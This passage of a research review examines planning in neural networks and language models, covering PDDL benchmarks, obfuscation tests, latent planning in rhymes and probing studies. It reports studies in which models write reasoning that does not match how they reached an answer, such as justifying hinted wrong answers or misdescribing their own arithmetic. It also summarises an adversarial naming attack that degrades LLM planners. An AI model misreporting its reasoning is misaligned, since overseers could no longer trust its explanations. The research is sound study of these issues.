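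The steering experiment by Bush and colleagues fits this reading, because the player still solved the level when they forced it to take the long way to the boxes. But they did not report whether the planned pushes stayed the same while the walk changed. Researchers could test this by blocking part of the player's path in the middle of a level. If the planned pushes stayed the same and only the walking route changed, the network would be keeping a push as a subgoal and finding another way to reach it.

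The training gave the network little reason to form larger steps than that. Half of the standard training levels take the agent no more than about 30 steps, and its memory has room for an arrow on every square, so it can plan the whole level in full detail.

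## Testing language models on planning problems with checkable answers

Nobody has traced a large language model's plans to individual weights, as researchers did with the Sokoban network. Most of the evidence comes from giving the models problems and checking their answers. A travel itinerary is hard to grade objectively, so planning researchers use problems with exact rules, where a program can check whether a plan works.

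### How a planning test works

Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions that change them. A task file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table one at a time. The core of a small task file looks like this:

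```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Block C sits on A, B stands by itself, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it. A hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, the hand can unstack C from A only if C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds C, and A is clear.

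The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A planner that put A on B first would have to undo that step, because the hand can't lift B while A is on top of it.

A checking program runs the plan one action at a time and rejects it if an action breaks a condition or if the goal does not hold at the end. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) added the other safeguards a fair test needs in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. (This Corrêa is not the Correa whose team studied human subgoals.) They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that a model was unlikely to have seen the answers. They also gave three classical planners, which are search programs that planning researchers wrote by hand, up to 30 minutes to solve each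 task.

Finally, they made an obfuscated copy of every task by replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The fact "(on c a)" might become "(qvz r7 m2)", with "qvz" replacing "on" throughout. The structure of the problem stays the same, so a classical planner does just as well on the copy, but a language model can no longer use the usual meanings of words like "on" and "stack".

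### The claim that language models cannot plan

Between 2022 and 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models failed at even simple tasks of this kind. The Blocksworld tasks in their benchmark, PlanBench, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Obfuscating the tasks made the models fail almost completely. The researchers argued that the models were retrieving something close to a plan from their training data, without working out what each action would do. As Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Kambhampati and colleagues held that language models have no internal world model. On this view, the models can help a planner, for instance by suggesting heuristics, but cannot produce correct plans alone.

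The argument relied heavily on obfuscation, which changes a puzzle's wording but keeps its logic. A model should fail on the reworded puzzle if it retrieves plans by their wording, but not if it works from the conditions and effects of each action. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later model, GPT-4.1, which solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 18% of obfuscated ones.

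But a model that can plan might still have trouble reading a problem written in random strings. In the same study, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did well on both the ordinary and the disguised puzzles. Its successful solutions to the disguised puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of written reasoning, far more than its solutions to the ordinary ones.

The first reasoning models were still weak on harder domains. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a later result from Valmeekam's group, in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10–12% of Sokoban problems by itself and about 43% when paired with external planning software.

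### Language models overtake classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues' tasks are much larger than those in PlanBench. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The test counted any valid plan, however long. Out of 360 tasks, the systems solved:

| System | Ordinary names | Obfuscated |
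|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

The planners Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both on ordinary tasks and came within three tasks of the better one on obfuscated tasks. So by early 2026, language models could produce correct plans by themselves, and the claim that they cannot was no longer true. Some of their valid plans have more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729.

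The models still solved fewer tasks when the tasks were obfuscated. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, a drop of about a quarter, and DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, but it wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on two domains. Childsnack involves making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these domains and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Gemini was weakest in Rovers, where a team of planetary vehicles collects samples and sends back data, and in Sokoban. It solved 16 Rovers tasks, compared with LAMA's 34, and 15 Sokoban tasks,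 compared with Scorpion Maidu's 22.

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Spanner, for example, a simple routine of collecting the spanners and then tightening the nuts works however many there are. Sokoban has no such routine, because every level is different.

A model might also recognise an obfuscated domain from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did so in its written reasoning, for instance identifying a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (a floor-painting domain), Sokoban and Transport, and never the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, obfuscation should have lowered its score far more in the domains it did not recognise. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134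 in the others. Recognition may help on particular tasks, but it does not account for the overall result.

The classical planners run on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. The planners also remain clearly better than the language models at finding the shortest plan.

Newer models still have trouble finding short plans. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) tested whether seven models could find the shortest complete solution without tools or feedback. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 100% for execution and coordination. They lost marks only for economy, scoring 0.75 to 0.83 out of 1, and their solutions were on average 8 to 13 moves longer than the shortest. Smaller models also failed on coordination,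 where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58%.

Success on one kind of problem does not guarantee success on another. On the planning part of *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about topology, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2%. At the easiest level, Astra scored 82% and people scored almost 100%.

### Why some tests still report failure

Monti and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2026 with a far simpler task. Their Sokoban levels are straight corridors with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep walking in one direction. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b on corridors between 5 and 100 squares long. Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and on long corridors the models failed almost every time.

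A corridor offers no choices, so it hardly tests planning. It mainly tests whether a model can count a long row of identical characters. Monti and colleagues give counting as the main cause of failure, and suggest that small errors build up. If a model has a probability p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ is about

(1 − p)^ℓ.

With p at 2%, that is 60% for 25 squares but 13% for 100.

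A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers let GPT-5-mini describe each corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner, which found the moves. Its results improved only modestly. It usually wrote valid PDDL, but often for a corridor of the wrong length. PDDL tasks like those of Corrêa and colleagues avoid this problem because every location has its own name, which helps explain how GPT-5 could write a valid 1,729-step plan. The corridor test also used weaker models and limited each answer to 32,768 tokens, which the models often reached on long corridors by repeating themselves.

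The choice of model also matters in Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They gave 40 small Blocksworld tasks to Qwen 2.5-72B, which predates the reasoning models in Corrêa and colleagues' table, and renamed more and more of the actions and facts. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions as more names were replaced.

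Only the names in the tasks changed, so the experiment clearly shows that names affect this model's performance. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 80% for the original tasks and from 26% to 55% for the fully renamed ones. Debnath and colleagues also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of what QwQ-32B used on disguised puzzles. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a model can do when it has enough tokens to work out what the new names mean.

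Names chosen to mislead can make a model's plans fail more often than random names do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make a stronger model's plans fail. On Blocksworld tasks in plain language, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 89% of the time with the usual names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the misleading names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 92%, 44% and 40%.

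DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the misleading names stood for when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to. In a simple navigation task, it also planned well once they rewrote the problem with its translations. So the model could understand the rules and could plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once. This is a real weakness, but it differs from the one the retrieval argument describes, because a model that only matched familiar wording would have had trouble recovering the meanings from the rules.

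### A routine for building towers

A model could find a valid plan by searching through possible actions, as LAMA does, or by following a method it has learned for that type of problem. Checking that the plan is valid doesn't show which it did. Bohnet and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by designing Blocksworld tasks for which they could calculate the shortest plan.

Each task starts with many towers and asks for a new tower made from particular blocks, the targets. In the main version, no two targets start in the same tower. If T is the set of targets and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the shortest plan takes

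C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

actions, where the sum covers all the targets. Every block on top of a target costs two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it on the table. The bottom block of the new tower stays where it is, and each of the others costs two more actions, one to lift it and one to stack it. With three targets at depths 4, 2 and 3, the hand has to remove nine blocks, which takes 18 actions. It then moves two targets into place, which takes 4, for a total of 22.

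Google's Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some very large tasks of this kind. The largest had 104 targets, one in each of 104 towers, and needed 766 actions. LAMA solved no task with more than 24 targets, and an A* planner solved none of these tasks. But Bohnet and colleagues gave the classical planners only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test, so this is not a fair comparison.

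More importantly, a model does not need to search to find these plans. The targets start in separate towers, so uncovering one never interferes with uncovering another. Clearing each target and then building the new tower from the bottom up always gives a shortest plan. LAMA has no such routine and has to consider the possible moves of many blocks at once.

To test whether Gemini depended on the simple routine, Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each starting tower. The shortest plan now sometimes moves a block straight onto the new tower, whereas the routine would first put it on the table and pick it up again later. Gemini found a shortest plan in 10% of these tasks, down from 21% in the original version, but it produced valid plans about as often. The paper's main text gives a valid-plan rate of about 58% for both versions, while its detailed results list 14 out of 43 (33%) for the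 original and 18 out of 50 (36%) for the harder one. Gemini wasted more moves in the harder version, typically using 25–35% more than necessary.

A wide search would probably have produced a different pattern. In the harder version with eight towers, LAMA's search found a shortest plan of 84 actions, while Gemini took 110. A system that compared many alternatives should have avoided some of those extra actions on such a small task. We would expect a longer plan like Gemini's from a system that kept following a routine after it stopped being the best one. Corrêa and colleagues saw the same behavior in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on Blocksworld, where the model often moved every block to the table and rebuilt from scratch, even when parts of the existing towers would have been useful.

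The amount of reasoning Gemini 3 Pro used is also consistent with following a routine. On tasks it solved, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length, or roughly 1,000 tokens for 22 actions and 36,000 for 766. A search that explored many alternatives would need more tokens per action as the number of blocks grew.

The evidence is still compatible with some search. Gemini also found shortest plans for two large tasks of the harder kind, with 28 and 72 towers, and the simple routine does not explain those plans. Bohnet and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step, but they cannot rule out that it repeats a familiar pattern of actions.

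### Searching in words

Language models seem to search when they have no routine to follow. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 19 model configurations pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 with medium reasoning, but only 15 with reasoning switched off. In the written reasoning that Rodríguez Salgado examined, models typically turned the picture into a grid of text and then listed paths square by square. They kept doing this even when told not to. The method resembles breadth-first search, which examines every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on.

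This is flat planning, since each step in the search is a move of one square. It also takes many more tokens as mazes grow. On 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 hit its token limit and solved only 4 of 10. A person could shorten the search by first choosing which gap in a long wall to aim for, but Rodríguez Salgado found no sign of spatial planning in the models' reasoning.

The search a model writes out may also influence its choices less than its length suggests. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the search tree from a model's written reasoning and finds that models do not act on deep look-ahead. Human experts do, and van Opheusden and colleagues found that looking further ahead is part of what makes experts better at four-in-a-row.

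### Whether the routine counts as an abstract step

In one of Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld examples, Gemini 3 Pro was given 50 blocks and had to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lay on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. In the published summary of its reasoning, the model traced which blocks were in the way and wrote a short outline: clear block 3, clear block 16, pick up block 3, stack it on block 16. It then listed the individual actions.

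The first two steps of the outline resemble abstract actions. "Clear this block" can stand for any number of primitive actions, and it applies to any tower. It also fits the definition of an option, because the agent can start it whenever something covers the block, its policy is to move the top block to the table, and it stops when the block is clear.

It does less well on the fourth item of the checklist, which requires the system to adopt the step before settling its details. Gemini listed all ten covering blocks before it wrote the outline, and the routine left nothing else to decide. The harder tasks with two targets per tower gave the model a reason to carry out the same step differently, by putting some of the blocks straight onto the new tower, but it mostly failed to do so. "Clear this block" therefore seems to work more like a fixed procedure than a subgoal that the model can reach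 in several ways.

Researchers could test this by limiting the space on the table. The usual way of clearing a block would then fail partway through, and the model would have to put some blocks on other towers. If it kept the goal of clearing the block and found somewhere else to put the remaining blocks, the step would meet the fourth item.

The model probably did not invent the routine either. Blocksworld has been a standard example in planning research for decades, so the training data very likely include explanations of how to solve it. There is better evidence that the routine transfers. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote their tasks as operations on a graph, without mentioning blocks or towers. Of 33 tasks that grew in several ways at once, Gemini found shortest plans for 14 in this form and 16 in the original. Either the routine does not depend on the usual words, or the model recognised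 the towers in the graph, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban.

In an unfamiliar problem, a model would have to find useful subgoals for itself. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability in small open models, using 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process. The questions cover whether an action is possible in a given state, what it would change, which states are reachable, and which facts are landmarks, meaning that they must become true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block example above, "A is clear" is a landmark because the hand cannot move A until C is off it. LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search.

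The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two separate abilities better than one. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ is a system's ability to reason about single actions, θ₂ is its ability to reason about reachability and landmarks, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much of each ability the question requires. The function σ turns each difference between ability and requirement into a number between 0 and 1. The chance of a correct answer is the product of these two numbers, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the system has only an 18% chance of answering correctly.

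Huang and colleagues found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at checking each step of a plan but hardly better at finding landmarks, the intermediate states that a plan has to pass through. Prompts that explicitly asked for landmarks did not help consistently. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

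The third item on the checklist requires that the outline guide the model's actions, and none of these tests shows whether Gemini's did. Google's interface gives only a summary of the model's reasoning, so researchers can't test this by editing the outline. They could with an open model, but that test would still miss any plan the model forms without writing it down.

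## Finding plans inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but it could represent a later word before it writes the ones leading up to it. A latent plan is an internal representation of a later output that shapes the words before it. Researchers have mostly looked for latent plans in rhyming verse, where the last word of a line must rhyme with the line before.

### A rabbit at the line break

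In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues trace this work to a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model had considered rhymes in advance or only looked for one at the end of the line, the researchers broke its activity down into features, as Lin and colleagues later did with Leela. Features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

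When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a starving" would make no sense before "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

This is direct causal evidence, but the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the method missed some or the model does not always plan. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar sign of planning in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its method translates a model's activations into readable text, and the text for one couplet gives "rabbit" as the rhyme before the model writes it. Like a probe's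 output, such a translation does not show that the model uses the information.

### Why "accountant" needs "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for a latent plan. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that the word fits. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is". That would be forward planning only, because "is" fits any capital.

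In one simple test, a model must choose the article that fits a word it has not yet written. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the sentence activates features for "accountant". These activate other features that favour "an" over "a", and the model writes "an".

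Hanna and Ameisen compared how well five Qwen-3 models chose between "a" and "an". All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but "a" is also the more common article. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. The 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better on "an", but only the 14-billion model got it right more than 80% of the time.

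The researchers then intervened on the features for the planned word. Setting them to zero made models less likely to write "an" where they had succeeded. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had failed, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help.

Much of the "accountant" features' effect on "an" passes through intermediate features for choosing an article. The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features favour "an" directly because the two words often occur together. They froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly, and the effect became much weaker.

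The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. But Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of planning with "is 1", which isn't a stock phrase. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can write "is". Smaller models could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

### Rhyming without much preparation

Couplets require more preparation, but the Qwen-3 models did little. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, usually after starting the second line without a particular ending planned. Near the end of that line, features that track the position in the line made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

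Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning at the end of the first line by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written with and without this change, then had the model finish both sets while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme about equally often in both sets, whereas it should have found it more often after the changed lines if those had led up to it.

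The larger models showed some signs of planning over a shorter distance. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active a few tokens before they wrote it. When the researchers activated such features in ordinary prose, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase that led to the word, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this is the beginning of a planning ability that even larger models have more fully.

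### How a probe can mislead

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui looked for signs that 14 models from three families represent a rhyme before writing it. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the model's activity at the line break. The probes did well in the largest model of each family. Their advantage over probes at the first word of the new line grew with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38 in the Gemma-3 family. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average, and in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

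On this evidence, all three families seem to plan the rhyme at the line break. The researchers then tested this with activation patching. They ran a prompt containing "a sudden sense of fright", but replaced the model's activity at the line break with its activity from a prompt containing "a sudden sense of fear". If the model was using a plan stored there, its second line should rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They repeated the test at the last word of the first line. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer.

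| Model | Replaced at the line break | Replaced at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3 70B | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break to choose its rhyme. The other models also had information about "fright" there, enough for a probe to predict a word like "night", but they chose the rhyme using "fright" itself. The information at the line break may be a by-product of attention, which gathers information from earlier words whether or not the model uses it later.

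In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for patching all the activity in the best single layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, though the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large. It also measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it doesn't show that the model chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme.

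### Where the studies disagree

After testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Maar and colleagues reached the much broader conclusion that implicit planning is universal. They steered each model by adding to its activity the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with *Where's the Plan?*. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and they count this as forward planning.

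But changing the activity at the last word is much like changing the word itself. A model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would also respond to this change, because its rhyme still has to match that word. The case for planning in all 23 models therefore depends on the evidence of backward planning.

Maar and colleagues measured how strongly a line's words lead to its ending. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed "trick", hid the first line, and had the model complete the second. If the remaining words led toward the rhyme, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance. All 23 models did better than chance. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to theirs.

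This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets, and the design of the tests may explain why. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line. The model could then find a rhyming word even when the earlier words had not led up to one, which would hide a weak effect. Hiding the first line makes weak effects easier to see, but a shared theme could also produce them. Lines ending in "night" are often about darkness or stars, and a second line on the same theme is likely to end in "light" even if the model did not plan a rhyme. Maar and colleagues estimate chance from how often other rhymes occur, which does not rule out this explanation.

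The results on articles are easier to reconcile. In Maar and colleagues' experiment, steering towards "heart" instead of "eye" made all 23 models use "a" more and "an" less. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model picks the right article without steering, and a small model can fail at that even if steering shifts which article it uses.

Models can also solve the same problem in different ways, so a good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both represented "habit" in advance and changed the words before it. Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion in "had to grab" combined only at the last word.

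### A subgoal of the smallest kind

"End on rabbit" counts as a subgoal. Many different lines could end on that word, so choosing it leaves the rest of the line open, which is part of what the fourth item on the checklist requires. But it is a single subgoal that covers only a handful of tokens. Someone planning a trip to Paris combines several large steps in sequence and can drop the whole sequence if the last step fails. None of the rhyme experiments shows a model doing this.

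Researchers could at least test whether Claude keeps "rabbit" as a subgoal by preventing it from writing "like" in the second line and checking whether the line still ends with "rabbit".

It is also unclear whether language models compare alternatives. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit", but the experiment did not show that the model worked out where each word would lead. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for information about rejected options in pairs of small worlds described in text. In each pair, the model made the same choice in both worlds, but the rejected option that led onwards was different. A probe identified that option 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

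Sion stresses that this does not show that the information was absent. Such a test has to be built carefully, since in an earlier version a probe could recognise the chosen option and identify the other by elimination. Sion also cites work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that models' internal activity preserved information about correct continuations the models did not use.

### Code and stories

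Planning is more useful in code than in verse, because an early choice in code can make a later line impossible. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classed a task as planned if a feature represented a later token and suppressing that feature removed the later token and changed both the next token and those in between. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The results for the other 36 were unclear.

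In one task, the model had to write a program that sorts pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for "2" made the model write a faulty recursive method instead of the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6.

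The second example looks like a choice between two approaches, a larger step than a single token, but it may not be evidence of a plan. The earliest feature responsible was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, so it may instead have affected how the model understood the task. In another test, the version of the model without instruction tuning had features for both "2" and a minus sign, which was a wrong continuation, and it wrote the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features made it write the right one. Damage to a network rarely corrects its mistakes, so this is better evidence that the features were steering the solution.

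Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked further ahead, measuring distance in story events. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, averaging about 12 main events each. Another model labelled each event as a change in a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. "A relationship changes" is closer to an abstract step than "rabbit", because a writer can choose it without deciding who quarrels with whom.

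Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how common each type was overall. Beyond the next event, however, they did not reliably beat predictors given only the text so far. For example, a reader can guess from a page of two characters arguing that their relationship will change.

The researchers then used a probe for relationship events to steer OLMo-3.1-32B. At the second-highest strength, steering in one direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering in the other lowered it by 24. The same method did not work in Gemma-4-31B, although its probes predicted the next event equally well. The researchers steered OLMo at every token, so the result shows that they could make a story more social throughout. As Jung and colleagues say, it does not show that the model normally uses the information the probe detects to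 plan its next event.

### Whether written reasoning shows the plan

A reasoning model's written working does not always show its plan, because the model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, for instance with a hint, and the models often wrote a justification for it. Later work found this in newer reasoning models too. In these cases the answer is the latent plan, and the written steps are the context the model prepares for it.

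A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When the Anthropic team asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

On other problems, the model cannot work out the answer before it writes the steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer at each point in its reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In Qwen3-32B, the probe was right 51% of the time after the second-to-last digit, no better than guessing, and 94% after the last. The answer seems to have become available only when the model finished the written count. Without written reasoning,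 the model did little better than chance.

On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues used this to skip the reasoning whenever the early prediction was confident. Qwen3-32B then skipped it on 16% of common-sense questions and none of the counting problems, and its accuracy across all the tasks hardly fell. So whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer depends on the problem, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

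Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a short planning horizon. Their evidence fits that view, but it is possible to have a plan without knowing the answer. A person who decides to count the sevens and then check whether the total is even has a complete plan with two large steps, but doesn't yet know the answer. The researchers probed for the answer, the length of the reasoning and the next eight tokens, so they could have missed a plan of that kind.

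Probes for future actions come closer to testing this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the activity of GPT-OSS-20B before and after it writes its reasoning. After the reasoning, the best probe predicted the next action 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five actions or more, the best predictions came from activity before the reasoning. The probe got all of the next five actions right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

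The model may start with a rough route, and writing may then focus it on the next move. But 7.3% is still low, and an agent that often repeats the same move could be predicted better than chance even without a plan. To find out whether the agent follows the early route or the written one, researchers would have to change each separately and see how its actions change.

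## Testing whether a built-in hierarchy beats flat planning

Abstract steps are hard to find inside a trained network because nobody knows beforehand what form they would take. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a system with one level that sets subgoals and another that works out how to reach them. They then compare it with a system that plans only with primitive actions. If abstract steps matter, the hierarchical system should perform better when both have the same training data and computation.

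Comparisons often fall short of this standard. If a puzzle solver reaches a solution through five subgoals, each eight moves apart, it has visited 40 positions, but a researcher who counts only the subgoals will report five. A hierarchical system also usually has an extra network, so it may win simply because it is larger. If people choose the subgoals, they have already done part of the planning. If researchers test only tasks where flat planning is bound to fail, they show that hierarchy can help but not how often it does.

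### Why learned hierarchies disappointed

Much of the early work on learned hierarchies used options, which tend to shrink to single steps if the agent can end them early while it is still learning them. To prevent this, researchers tried giving the agent a small penalty whenever it ended an option. But the penalty is lowest if the agent never ends one, so a single option can take over the whole task and leave the upper level with one choice at the start. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng et al., 2026) describes both failures, each of which leaves the agent with flat control.

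Some hierarchical agents beat flat ones, but not always because of planning. In 2019, Ofir Nachum and colleagues tested the proposed advantages of hierarchy separately on simulated movement and navigation tasks, and traced most of the benefit to better exploration. An agent that picks a new random direction at each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it ends up about 32 steps away and is more likely to come across a reward. Flat agents with exploration methods modelled on this behaviour did about as well as the hierarchical ones.

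Researchers can rule out this explanation by training both systems on the same recordings, so that neither gathers its own experience. Most newer comparisons do this.

### Subgoal search in puzzles

In subgoal search, one network looks at a puzzle position and proposes several positions that a solution might pass through a few moves later. Another network works out the moves that lead to each proposed position, and a third estimates how far each position is from the solution. The search extends the most promising position first, much as A* does, but each branch of its tree spans several moves.

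Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, compared two methods of this kind with three flat searches on the Rubik's Cube, Sokoban, sliding-tile puzzles and proofs of mathematical inequalities. For each problem, they collected about 500,000 solutions as training data and gave every method the same network for estimating distance. They counted every position a method visited, including those between subgoals.

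By this measure, subgoals had a large advantage on the Rubik's Cube and the sliding-tile puzzle when the training solutions came from several different solvers, but no advantage when they all came from one solver.

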